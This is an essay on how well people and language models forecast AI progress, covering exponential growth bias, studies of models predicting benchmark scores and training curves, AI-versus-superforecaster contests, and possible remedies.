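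The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also too low, because it included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by 3.2 gives about $20 billion, still a third below the outcome. The rest of the error came from faster growth. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Applying those rates separately to OpenAI's $5.5 billion and Anthropic's $0.9 billion gives about $28 billion, close to the outcome. To predict this, forecasters would have had to look at each company separately and trust that Anthropic could keep growing tenfold.

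Cotra's forecast for 2026 is an even clearer case of an underestimate without the bias. In January, the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster growth and forecast 24 hours. Adding the previous year's gain would have given only eight or nine. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. If 100 is right, the January forecast has a θ of 0.48, even though Cotra compounded the growth correctly.

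Some forecasts were too low for reasons other than a failure to compound growth. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, Epoch AI found that forecasters who gave reasons often said only that the test was difficult, without extending the trend in past scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that does well on such a test looks dangerous. Todd's low estimate for famous mathematical problems came from doubt that success on problems with known answers would carry over to new discoveries.

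New methods explain some of the largest forecasting errors. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms, so someone who extended the trend correctly would still have forecast too little progress. Reasoning models later changed the trend again, and Epoch AI's analysis found both a one-time jump and a steeper trend.

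Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how quickly such news can turn underestimates into overestimates. People who took the 2025 survey before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result. After o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the median forecast was about 10% too high. The announcement gave people new information about AI's abilities and how fast they could improve, but it didn't make people better at calculating compound growth.

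Exponential growth bias seems to have played some part. Todd admits that he used to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as two percentage points instead of a doubling, which is almost exactly this bias, and says he had corrected this by the end of 2025. The bias may also have affected the 2022 forecasts of training costs, which covered eight years of rapid growth. But a commenter on the newsletter's article who had read the tournament's report noted that the experts started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, so deference to the group may have mattered more.

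Most of the forecasters whose reasons are known follow AI closely and are used to thinking in growth rates. The bias may well be stronger in the general public, whose forecasts were among the lowest in Todd's comparison.

Asking forecasters for both a growth rate and a final value would help distinguish neglected compounding from a wrong growth rate. A forecaster who starts from a time horizon of five hours and expects it to double every 207 days should expect almost 200 hours after three years. If the forecaster answered 50 hours, they would have neglected compounding. If they answered 200 and the outcome was 1,000, they would have compounded correctly but expected growth that was too slow.

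## What language models predict about AI progress

Language models have expected too little AI progress in some tests and too much in others. When asked about record benchmark scores, they assumed a sharp slowdown, but they also expected AI research agents to make improvements that never happened. Some studies report only the size of the errors, so they don't show whether models underestimate growth. None of the five studies described here asked models about METR's time horizon or used the questions that human expert panels have answered, so their results can't be compared directly with the human record.

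### GPT-4's expectations about superhuman AI

In 2024, models often refused to speculate about the future, so Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used an indirect method that psychologists had developed for people. In one test, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted his age at death. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction, presented it as another man's age, and asked again. After a few rounds, the starting age no longer affects the answers, which settle into a stable pattern. That pattern should reflect the model's prior, which is what it expects before it knows anything about the particular man.

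The method rests on Bayes' rule. If d is the stated age and h the predicted lifespan, a forecaster who follows the rule answers according to

p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) · p(h)

where p(h) is the prior. Drawing h from p(h|d) and a new d from p(d|h), over and over, eventually produces values of h that follow p(h). This works only if the model's answers obey Bayes' rule at least roughly.

For everyday quantities such as film lengths and baking times, the most common values in GPT-4's priors matched people's. But people overestimate how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's priors were more accurate.

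Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a year in which human-level AI had supposedly arrived and asked it to predict when superhuman AI would follow. For the next round, they replaced the first year with a random one between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. After 12 rounds in each of 100 separate chains, the median answer was 2042. For comparison, they cite surveys of AI experts that gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

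Nobody can check this forecast yet, and it may be an estimate of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI rather than of the date. If GPT-4 always answered that superhuman AI would come nine and a half years after human-level AI, whatever the year, repeating the procedure would also give a median of about 2042. The date would then follow from the researchers' decision to start the range in 2024.

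### Dates of scientific results

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict when particular scientific results would appear. The results came from eight fields, including AI, and appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The test, called CUSP, also includes yes-or-no questions, half of which use claims that came true by a given date. The other half use altered versions that did not, for example because they set a higher score.

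The date errors in the table cover only results that appeared after a model's training data ended. The last two columns cover all results.

| Model | Training data end | Average date error | "Yes" to claims that came true | "Yes" to claims that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 months late | 64% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 months late | 27% | 30% |
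| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 months late | 47% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 25.6 months late | 18% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 months late | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 months late | 19% | 23% |

The dates all six models predicted were too late on average, but even an excellent forecaster's would be on this test, because it includes only results that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose a model's training data end in August 2025, and a result is equally likely to appear in any of the next 40 months. The best single guess is about month 20. But the test includes the result only if it appears in the first seven months, in which case the guess is about 16 months late on average. GPT-5.4's average error was smaller than 16 months.

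The yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, since they include claims that did not come true. A forecaster who expects too little progress should answer no too often, whether or not the claims came true, and one who expects too much should answer yes too often. Three models mostly answered no, two mostly answered yes, and DeepSeek-R1 was balanced. GPT-5.4 accepted 60% of the claims that did not come true, so its late dates do not reflect general pessimism about science.

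A model can give contradictory predictions about the same event when the form of the question changes. When asked whether an AI system of limited size would reach certain scores on three benchmarks by August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered yes, with 70% confidence. But when asked for the date this would happen, it answered July 2026, also with 70% confidence.

GPT-5.4 overestimated AI progress in another example, where it could search the web. The question was whether any system would score at least 90% on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, by June 2025. The model found scores of about 85%, cited the rapid pace of improvement and answered yes. No system had reached 90% by then.

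The models estimated the dates of AI results more accurately than those of results in any other field. But the score used for this comparison treats guesses that are too early and too late the same way, so it doesn't show whether the models' errors about AI were mostly too late.

### Records on AI benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also asked the six models about benchmark scores after April 2026. In one question, they told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, was 79.6% in April, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted. This is weak evidence that the models tend to guess late, because the event came so soon after the question that any wrong guess would almost certainly be late.

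Their forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, are more informative. The best score without tools such as web search was 56.8% in April 2026. The last row of the table shows where the score would go if the odds, score/(100 − score), kept growing by the same percentage each month as before. The calculation uses a record of 21.6% in June 2025, which appears in another of the study's questions.

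| Forecaster | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 64% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 64% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Earlier pace continues | 77% | 90% | 96% |

Relative to the earlier pace, the forecasts for October 2026 have a θ between 0.49 and 0.90. Neglect of compounding can't explain this, because someone who added the same number of percentage points every month would have answered 78%, slightly more than the figure in the table. The models forecast gains of 2 to 11 points in six months, though the record had been rising by about 21 points every six months.

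A slowdown was a reasonable guess. Two past scores give only an uncertain trend, and if some of the exam's answer keys are wrong, scores will level off below 100%. The forecasts for October 2026 are now due, but Wu and colleagues published them before then, so they had no outcomes to compare them with.

Some of the forecasts are also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 predicted a record of 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, although a record can't decrease. It evidently did not base both forecasts on a single growth curve.

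The study includes two more benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages). The best scores on them were already 94.6% and 92.6%, which left little room for a forecast to be too low.

### Scores predicted from a description

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict a benchmark score before anyone runs the benchmark. The researchers collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote descriptions of the tests that left out their names and results. From these descriptions, GPT-5 predicted scores collected in 2025 with an average error of 14.8 points. Always guessing the average score would have given an error of 23.0 points. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's error was only slightly higher, at 15.5 points.

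In a small pilot, seven doctoral students predicted 140 of the scores. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average score. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same questions.

The study does not establish whether GPT-5's predictions were mostly too low or too high, because an average error ignores direction. Park and colleagues also report the correlation between predictions and scores, but it would be the same if every prediction were 15 points lower. The task also provides little evidence about growth predictions, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o stay the same while the benchmarks vary.

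### The outcomes of machine-learning experiments

AI progress comes partly from many small experiments, and models increasingly choose which of them to run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how much an idea will help. It used eight tasks from past machine-learning competitions, such as predicting New York taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Three models proposed changes to a working program, made them and measured the new score. In one case, averaging the program's predictions with those of an added model reduced a measure of error from 0.432 to 0.361.

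The researchers asked for ideas that would worsen the score as often as for ideas that would improve it. Five models then predicted the effect of each idea from the task, the program and the proposed code change. The analysis covers 269 ideas and expresses each effect relative to the typical spread of effects on its task.

| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
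|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. For ideas that improved the score by two units, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 units on average. The models also underestimated the damage from harmful ideas. Overall, their predictions were not skewed towards better or worse results.

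Chance alone can make predictions look too low when outcomes are large. Suppose an idea is worth one unit, but luck in training is equally likely to add or subtract another, so the outcome is either two units or zero. The best prediction is one unit, which will look too low whenever the outcome is two, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

The last column starts from the prediction instead of the outcome, which avoids this problem. It can be calculated from the other two columns, because for straight-line fits the two slopes multiply to R². For every extra unit of change that Claude Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual change was 0.8 units larger on average. For Kimi K3, it was about 0.6. The predicted effects were too large given the models' limited accuracy, so someone who chose experiments by these predictions would have got less improvement than they expected.

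More reasoning made the three strongest models more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly improved.

### The course of a training run

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first fifth of a training run's curve and asked how it would continue. They used 682 real runs and gave the models each run's settings, a description and parts of the code. In most of these runs, the curve shows the loss, a measure of a model's mistakes, which typically falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. In others, it shows the reward in reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts.

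The researchers compared 11 language models with methods that include LC-PFN, a neural network built to extend learning curves. They measured skill relative to a forecast that repeats the last value seen. A score of 0 means no improvement on that forecast, and 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
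| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Language models did best relative to curve fitting when the data were noisy or sparse. Adding the complete curves of three related training runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39%.

The skill score doesn't measure the direction of errors, so it can't show whether models predicted too little improvement. The study's few details about direction are mixed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given only the curve of a pre-training run, 60 of its 287 forecasts were far below every loss up to that point, which probably means it predicted too much improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol slightly underestimated the harm from one code change, predicting that loss would rise by 0.098 when it rose by 0.116.

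Zhao and colleagues also tested models' forecasts of AI research agents' scores, which comes closer to predicting AI progress. An agent works on a task for hours, and its best score so far rises in steps separated by long flat stretches. The models predicted gains on these curves that did not occur. For single runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 of −0.05, so neither did better than assuming the agent would not improve. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol what the task was increased its error by 27%.

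The models overestimated progress here, but the design makes this likely. A best score can't fall, so any forecast of improvement during a flat stretch will be too high. When the models saw all the runs on a task together, they predicted the median final score with a skill of about 0.33, no better than a simple statistical method. They were better at judging which tasks still had room for improvement.

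### Three reasons for a low forecast

A model's forecast of AI progress can be too low because the model neglects compounding, has old training data, or repeats human forecasts that were too low. The first two causes produce different patterns of error across forecasts for several future dates. Suppose the time horizon is 17 hours today and grows 3.4-fold a year, the long-run rate that METR originally estimated. One model's training data end a year ago, when the time horizon was five hours, and the model uses that figure as the current one. Another model starts from today's figure but adds 12 hours each year, the same amount as the past year's gain.

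| Forecast for | Correct | Year-old data | Compounding ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 58 hours | 17 hours | 29 hours |
| In 2 years | 197 hours | 58 hours | 41 hours |
| In 3 years | 668 hours | 197 hours | 53 hours |

Old data make every forecast too low by the same factor of 3.4, while neglecting compounding makes the first forecast too low by a factor of two and the last by a factor of almost 13. A model that knows the current date could avoid the error from old data by extending the trend over the missing year. If a model repeats human forecasts, its errors would not reliably follow either pattern, because its answers would match published figures and contain whatever errors the human forecasters made.

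None of the five studies separates all three reasons. The prompts about Humanity's Last Exam gave the current record, so the models did not start from an outdated score, but they may not have known how fast the record had been rising. The exam came out in January 2025, after the training data of four of the six models ended. GPT-5.4's training data run to August 2025, almost two years later than GPT-4o's, but its forecast for October 2026 was only one point higher.

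The errors in the models' guesses about when scientific results would appear also don't depend in any simple way on the age of the training data. GPT-4o's data end only two months before Llama 3.3's, but its guesses were 36 months late on average, and Llama's were five months late. Llama's apparent accuracy may be luck, because many of its guesses fell around mid-2025, close to when many of the results appeared.

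To check whether missing knowledge caused the errors, Wu and colleagues let models search for older information. They scored predicted dates from 0 to 1, with 1 for the exact month. For results after a model's training data ended, this search raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.24 to 0.31 and left Claude Sonnet 4.5's almost unchanged. With unrestricted search, which could find the result itself, GPT-5.4 scored 0.75. The restricted search seems to have stopped where each model's training data ended. If so, it could supply facts the model had failed to recall but nothing more recent, so the experiment doesn't test whether outdated knowledge caused the errors.

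Evidence that models repeat human forecasts is just as limited. GPT-4's median of 2042 for superhuman AI is earlier than the dates in both expert surveys, so the model did not simply copy either one, but it could have picked up a similar date from other writing about AI. A better test would compare a model's forecasts with published ones on many questions, especially if it also included questions with no published forecasts.

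No one has tested whether language models neglect compounding when they predict AI progress. The machine learning experiments involve single changes, and training curves usually level off, so neither can test for it. The lowest forecasts, those for Humanity's Last Exam, rose more slowly than even a straight-line extrapolation would, which fits an assumption that progress would slow better than it fits neglect of compounding.

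Whether models predict too little or too much growth may depend partly on the information in the prompt. For Humanity's Last Exam, models were given a single score and predicted little growth. When Merrill and colleagues gave models many past values of a growing series, the more capable ones often predicted that the growth would continue for longer than it did. Researchers could test whether the missing history caused the low forecasts by giving the same models the same benchmark question with and without past scores.

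## Relying on language models to forecast AI

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about the news. That record is weak evidence of how well they forecast AI progress, because forecasting contests rarely include questions about how much a quantity will grow. A wrong growth rate or an outdated starting figure can also cause a larger error in a two-year forecast of AI than a moderate exponential growth bias would.

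### Contests between models and people

ForecastBench tests models on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), after adjusting for question difficulty. Models had already overtaken the general public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

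Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, automated systems built on language models. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

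ForecastBench's comparison of superforecasters with today's systems rests on a statistical extrapolation, because the superforecasters answered its questions only once, in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the questions resolved so far favour short horizons and topics with plenty of data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute behind ForecastBench itself concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though the sample is small.

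Results from tests on past events deserve less trust. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests often leak the answers. For example, a search for "jan 6" limited to articles from before 2020 returned pages about American politics, an association that only arose in 2021. Models can also copy human forecasts. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model could repeat the market's odds. When its prompt on ForecastBench included market prices, GPT-4.5 made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

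The main limitation for forecasts of growth is that yes-or-no questions don't show how much growth a forecaster expects. A typical ForecastBench question asks whether an expected inflation rate will be higher in a year. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark had no questions asking for a number or quantiles. The institute planned to add quantile questions in the fall of 2026.

Metaculus does ask for numbers, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Its bots beat the professionals slightly on such questions in the spring, by 3.47 points, but there were only 21 questions, and they resolved within months. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by 35% in three months, and a forecaster with a θ of 0.2 would expect 27%. The forecast of the quantity would be only 6% too low, and an error that small is easy to miss among the others.

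Asking a chatbot a single question is also different from using the systems that win these contests. The winner of the spring bot tournament searched for news through several services and combined the results of several runs. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

Some habits that help on ordinary questions may hurt on questions about AI. In its prompt for yes-or-no questions, Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice about elections and treaties, but a forecaster who follows it may expect too little change in a quantity that has been doubling every seven months.

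Alexander writes that forecasting generally works but that AI is an exception, because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. It has since solved one. This case is weak evidence by itself, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but it fits the pattern of earlier underestimates.

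### The sizes of possible errors

Suppose the best models today have a time horizon of 10 hours, and that it doubles every seven months, close to METR's original estimate. In 24 months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(24/7), or 10.8, to 108 hours. The table shows how a single mistake would change the forecast.

| Forecast | Calculation | Growth factor | Time horizon | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2^(24/7) | 10.8 | 108 hours | 0 |
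| Neglects a fifth of compounding | 2^(0.8 × 24/7) | 6.7 | 67 hours | 0.20 |
| Takes a figure 12 months old as current | 2^(24/7) / 2^(12/7) | 3.3 | 33 hours | 0.50 |
| Adds the past year's gain twice | 1 + 2 × (1 − 2^(−12/7)) | 2.4 | 24 hours | 0.63 |
| Assumes doubling every 4 months | 2^(24/4) | 64 | 640 hours | −0.75 |

A θ of 0.2, the median that Stango and Zinman estimated for American households, makes the forecast too low by a factor of 1.6. The old starting figure makes it too low by a factor of 3.3, and the wrong doubling time makes it almost six times too high. Only the forecast that ignores compounding altogether is lower than the one based on old data. Recent models can calculate well enough to account for compounding, although they may still project growth as a straight line.

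The doubling time matters most and is hard to estimate. Seven months fits the long-run trend, while Greenblatt's estimate for early 2025 was about four and a half. If the true figure is four, a forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months and compounds perfectly will be too low by a factor of six and will look badly biased, with a θ of 0.43.

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed widens the range further. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. A lasting speed-up of that size, applied to a doubling time of seven months, would give growth of between 22-fold and about 1,250-fold in two years. Growth could also stop. If it stopped after 12 months, the time horizon would reach only 33 hours, and the "correct" forecast of 108 hours would be more than three times too high.

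Errors in the same direction multiply, so a forecaster who uses the old figure and also has a θ of 0.2 would predict about 20 hours. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a correct forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster reasoned well. For example, someone who assumes a doubling time of four months and neglects 43% of the compounding also arrives at 108 hours.

### Errors shared by users and models

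A user's wording can introduce an error before the model calculates anything. Someone might write that the time horizon rose by seven hours in the past year, to 10 hours, and ask where it will be in two years "if it keeps rising like that". The model may well answer 24 hours, because the wording seems to imply linear growth.

It is less clear whether a biased user makes a model biased. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for nine biases such as anchoring and loss aversion, but not for exponential growth bias. Each model faced the same decisions with no earlier message from a user, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed one of the nine biases. A language model wrote the messages, and three others checked them.

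Without a message from a user, the models' average bias score was between 0.34 and 0.44. A biased message raised the score by 0.02 to 0.05 in six of the eight models. A neutral message usually raised it more, and the difference was significant in five models, perhaps because the models detected the bias in the biased message and counteracted it. A message that showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, did not make a model especially prone to that bias.

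These results give little reason to think that a model will assume linear growth just because its user tends to. They don't cover questions that themselves assume linear growth, as in the example above. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take, was the only bias that rose in all eight models. Applied to AI research, it would lead to forecasts that overestimate progress.

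Asking several models offers less protection than one might hope. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 past Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three models put the chance of "yes" too high on average. If three forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

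√((1 + 2r) / 3)

With a correlation of r = 0.77 between the models' errors, the average of three models' forecasts has an error only 8% smaller than that of a single model. If r were 0.2, the error would be 32% smaller.

Part of the 0.77 correlation reflects events that nobody could have predicted, so it does not show that the models made the same mistakes in reasoning. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. Averaging can't fix the errors caused by unpredictable events either.

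Other studies did find shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, and more accurate models made more similar errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models making live trading decisions shared an optimistic bias, even though each was asked separately. Shared errors can also be underestimates. All six models in Wu and colleagues' study expected the record on Humanity's Last Exam to rise more slowly than before, so asking another of them would not have exposed a mistake.

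Models may help more when they respond to each other. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts became more accurate when three different models reviewed one another's answers, but not when three copies of the same model did. Adding more forecasters does not remove the need to choose good ones. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, while the ten best were almost level with them.

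### People who forecast with AI help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), the main experiment on how AI assistants affect people's forecasts, found a benefit, though a confident number from an assistant could lead people to abandon a better estimate of their own. In the experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an assistant as they worked. Some had an assistant instructed to forecast like a superforecaster. Others had one that the researchers had made overconfident and inclined to ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

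Both assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of the control group, which used a weaker model. One question strongly influenced this result. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, so bad advice may have reduced people's accuracy, though they still did better than the control group. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't show where the improvement came from. People may have ignored the assistant's numbers and used the facts it supplied. If they relied on the numbers, a forecast of AI progress that was wrong by a factor of six would mislead them.

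Spiro tested whether Metaculus users deferred to language models by checking whether their forecasts moved towards the models' after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Across 179 questions the forecasts did move that way, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test was weak because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people can have been using ChatGPT for forecasting and the three models in the study did not yet exist.

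### Remedies and the evidence for them

Several simple changes to a question might improve a language model's forecast about AI. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, and some of it only from studies of people.

| Remedy | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| State growth as a doubling time | Large improvement | No known test |
| Ask for the calculation | Working in steps raised estimates | Small gain on loan questions, none on yes-or-no forecasts |
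| Supply current data | No known test | News helped in finance and hurt in technology |
| Ask separately when the trend could break | No known test | A general warning helped little |
| Ask for quantiles | Ranges for AI revenue were too narrow | Upper values were mostly too low |
| Compare with a simple curve fit | No known test | Simple methods won on some tasks and lost on others |

The students in Schonger and Sele's study made much better estimates when they were given a doubling time. A model that can compound correctly may not need this help, but its user does. If a forecast includes the doubling time, such as seven months, the user can see the assumption that matters most and ask how the forecast would change if it were four months.

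Asking for the calculation has a similar benefit, because a user who can see the starting value, its date, the doubling time and the number of months can redo the arithmetic in a minute and spot an outdated figure. Better prompts have a poor record of making models more accurate, however. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts with a plain one, including some that told models to start from a base rate and reason step by step. None significantly changed accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper tested probability forecasts, so its result doesn't cover calculations of growth.

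Current data would remove the factor-of-3.3 error in the example, but news articles are a riskier source. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions, with and without ten news extracts per question. With the extracts, average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance but fell from 68% to 58% on technology. In one case, a model correctly forecast that the S&P 500 was unlikely to pass 6,050 on a certain day, then reversed its forecast when given headlines about record highs. Headlines about AI could have the same effect.

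However, each topic had only 25 questions, and GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not become less accurate on any topic. The safest approach is probably to give the model the latest measured value and its date, along with several earlier values, and to leave out commentary. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on forecasts of AI.

Merrill and colleagues found that models extended growth until it became absurd. A user could address this error by asking separately how likely growth is to stop or speed up, and what the value would be in each case. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that growth stops after 12 months, a 50% chance that it continues, and a 30% chance that the doubling time falls to four months. The possible growth factors are 3.3, 10.8 and 64. The median is 10.8, but the average is about 25, and someone preparing for the faster case needs to know that growth could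 be 64-fold.

The value in each case is a conditional forecast. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement. Models also greatly overestimated the chance of rare disruptions in the strategy game that Lee and colleagues used, so the probabilities need as much scrutiny as the values.

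Quantiles show whether a forecast accounts for such possibilities. If a model's p10 and p90 for the example are 90 and 130 hours, its forecast leaves almost no uncertainty about the doubling time. But the values are unreliable. In both the measles data and the strategy game, outcomes exceeded the models' p75 more than half the time, so the true p90 may be well above the model's.

A simple curve fit is the easiest check to carry out without a language model, and it did well at predicting AI's own forecasting skill. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to past ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In a survey a few months later, according to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.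 AI likely matched them in July 2026. The survey answers could still turn out right because they were about beating superforecasters, not just matching them, but they now look less accurate than the straight-line projection.

A fitted trend can also be too low. Todd's March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were meant to continue existing trends, but they were too low. A large gap between a model's forecast and a fitted curve is therefore a reason to check the assumptions behind the forecast, but the curve may be the one that is wrong. Todd's rougher guide from the same period is that events the heads of AI companies expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.
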